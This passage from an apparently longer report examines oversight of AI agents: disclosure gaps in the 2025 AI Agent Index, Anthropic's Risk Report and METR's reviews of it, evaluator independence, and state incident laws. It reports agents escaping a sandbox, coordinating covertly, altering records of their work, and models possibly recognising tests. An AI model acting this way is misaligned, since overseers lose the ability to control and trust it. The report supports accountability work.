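- The prompt states limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as facts ("You do not have internet access").
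- A live monitor ends the exercise if the agent goes outside its scope.

These rules closely match the causes of the July cases, but they take time to set up. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models until the rules were in place. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

Anthropic had begun a broader security effort in April, months before it discovered the incidents. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Anthropic says this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where the incidents it reported in July occurred. It already knew how to block open connections and was doing so elsewhere. The Singapore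 document states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents across the industry, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

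## Outside reviews of developers' safeguards

Most of the evidence so far about which safeguards exist and how well they work comes from the companies that sell the agents. Outsiders can check it either by reading what developers publish, which covers many products but none deeply, or by persuading one company to show them its internal evidence.

### What developers disclose

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the first approach in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which documents 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025. That edition was still the latest on the index's website in June 2026.

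The researchers started with 95 candidates. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help, be able to change things on a computer, and do general-purpose work with little set-up. It also needed a large audience or a prominent developer, such as one valued at $1 billion or more. The final list has 12 chat applications (including Claude Code), five browser agents and 13 platforms where businesses build their own agents.

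Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from public documents, websites and demos, and at least one other person checked each entry. The researchers didn't test how the agents behave. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The Index gives no overall grade. Eight of its 45 fields concern safety and evaluation, for a total of 240 entries across the 30 products. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

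| What the developer discloses | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of its own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just the model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Manus and Moonshot's product each had information in one. Four products had no documented way to stop the agent, even though they run on their own. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

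Business platforms had the most gaps in public safety information, with 66% of their safety entries empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. Business platforms are also the only products in the Index that support Agent-to-Agent, a common format for messages between agents.

Nearly all 30 products in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. This confirms the concentration Hammond and colleagues expected, but it doesn't show that products sharing a model would fail at the same time.

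### Why a missing disclosure is weak evidence

An empty entry in the Index means "none found", which the researchers distinguish from "none", a confirmed absence. A developer may have a safeguard but not disclose it for security or commercial reasons, or because nobody documented it. The entries also describe the agent and not its underlying model, so a business platform's entry leaves out any safety training that OpenAI or Anthropic gave the model it runs on.

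Missing documentation is still some evidence that a product has no sandbox. Suppose 15 of the 30 products have a sandbox and their developers document it 60% of the time (the 15 and the 60% are invented). Nine products would then have a documented sandbox, the same number as in the Index, and six of the other 21 would have an undocumented one. The lack of documentation would lower the chance that a product has a sandbox from 50% to 29%.

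Disclosing a safeguard doesn't prove that it works. OpenAI's test agents got past their sandbox. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a well-publicised safeguard that was not running for some users for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic reported the gap itself.

In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that the Index reveals a "widening gap" between deployment and safety evaluation. The Index does show a large gap in public information, but it can't establish a trend, because it is a snapshot and the previous edition used different selection criteria and fields.

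The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally. Those include the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so the products in the Index may not pose the most serious risk.

### Anthropic's case that risk is low

Evidence about a developer's internal agents has to come from reviewers the developer gives access to. METR has done most of this work, much of it on Anthropic.

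Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses catastrophic risk from the models the company had by 15 July. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The argument rests on eight claims. The main ones are that Anthropic's models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that undetected misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely. Anthropic also claims that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in certain situations.

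Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had pervasive misalignment that went unnoticed. Its argument therefore depends more on such misalignment not existing than on containing it.

Anthropic gives four reasons to think it doesn't exist: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the details of how it trained these models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that each reason alone makes it "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely". Combining them this way is fair if the four can't all be wrong for the same reason. But a model that recognises tests could undermine at least the first and the last, and Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

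### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

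Jurkovic and colleagues also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because the internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

METR agreed that risk is low, but it had more confidence in the models' limited capability than in the safeguards. This makes the verdict less reassuring, because safety has to depend more on safeguards as models improve. The review covers models from mid-July, and Anthropic has since released more capable ones.

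The review was also light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their text but did neither, and METR says that Anthropic's comments changed none of its conclusions.

METR has repeatedly accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk while questioning the evidence for it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and its main disagreement was that models may notice when someone is testing them. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was harsher, finding that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk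 from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concludes that agents carry heightened risks because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. It also finds that current techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. This is compatible with METR's verdict, since an agent can be too unreliable to run a hospital's records and still be far from causing a catastrophe. The report came out in February, so it doesn't cover the summer's incidents.

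### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before METR's October review, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment. Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

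METR's November review had better terms than the October one. METR saw extensive non-public data, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether a redaction affected its findings.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and is too close to the people it reviews. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit.

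METR's published disagreements suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown, but they don't answer the objection that it lacks authority over developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that Anthropic's current safety policy drops its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that risk is under control. Amodei replied that the company needs the flexibility. If Calvin is right, a damning review would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't oblige it to stop anything.

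Even a fully independent reviewer would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on those tests. The essay gives a personal view, but because Cotra works at METR, it makes METR's own verdicts look less certain.

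METR had also agreed to work on an independent review of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July. It does not appear to have published that review by early December 2026. The October and November reviews cover sections of the *Risk Report*.

In a published follow-up letter to Anthropic about those incidents, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, a company that runs security tests of AI models, noticed unexpected outgoing network traffic before 23 July. The office also asked whether anyone collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. It said Anthropic's first response had not addressed this. The answers matter because missing logs and unread logs need different fixes.

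### Whether developers test groups before release

Anderson found in August that developers' system cards contain little about groups of agents, and Anthropic has conceded the same about its own automated audit. Anthropic has run experiments with up to 80 agents, but it published them as research, not as part of a decision to release a model.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes the company's approach, which combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Any of these methods could be applied to groups of agents, but a fixed test of one agent won't show what it does when it finds a note from another. Monitoring is more likely to show this, provided that someone connects the records of different agents.

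Google has published less on this subject. Its only agent-specific system card in the Index is for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which operates a computer through its screen, much as a person would.

Even Vending Bench Arena, the main exception Anderson found, would probably not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents know they have rivals and interact with them through a market, whereas OpenAI's test agents were never meant to interact. A closer test would involve launching a few hundred copies of an agent on separate tasks, some of them impossible, leaving them one shared service, and checking whether they start to communicate.

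Outside reviewers have come closer to addressing this question than the system cards have. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal one.

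The assessment ended on 16 March, about two months before OpenAI's agents left their first notes for each other. What the agents did differed somewhat from what METR had described, because OpenAI had launched them itself and knew they were running. But they did organise without the company's leaders understanding it, so the warning was partly right. METR also qualified its claim with "plausibly" and did not report that such a deployment had happened.

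### What surveys of companies can tell us

The best-known survey figures on ordinary companies' use of agents measure adoption rather than supervision. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,993 people in June and July 2025, and 62% said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

With that many respondents, chance alone would move the result by only about two percentage points. Who chose to answer and what counts as experimenting are larger sources of doubt. McKinsey reports that 23% were expanding their use of agents somewhere in the organisation and another 39% had only begun to experiment. The 23% figure is a better estimate of how many relied on agents for real work, but it is now well over a year old.

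McKinsey ran the survey and sells advice on adopting AI, so it gains if companies believe their competitors are moving quickly. Staufer and colleagues cite the survey but warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. They also cite McKinsey's estimate that agents could automate $2.9 trillion of US economic value by 2030. That estimate is less reliable than the 62% figure because it is a projection based on guesses about which work machines could do.

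Neither figure measures safeguards. A manager who reports "using agents" may not know whether staff have turned off the permission checks. The usage records from Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence on that question, even though they come from the sellers, because they show what people did rather than what someone remembers or believes.

### What the law will require

Three US states have passed laws that could improve this evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent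 audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

A legally required audit would answer part of Gyges's objection, because the developer couldn't cancel it, but it wouldn't answer Cotra's. If there is no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of a model, auditors may end up checking only that a company followed its own procedures.

The reporting rules will not cover most of the incidents described earlier. California's definition of a reportable incident mainly covers events that kill or injure people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. The false police tip and the PocketOS deletion would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face might, because some agents tried to alter the records of their work, but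 OpenAI could dispute that this meets the definition.

None of the three laws appears to address delegation among agents. Their duties fall on companies that develop the most advanced models, so they generally don't cover a business platform that builds agents from another company's model. In California, an incident report must give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all of that without saying how many agents took part or which ones assigned work to the others.
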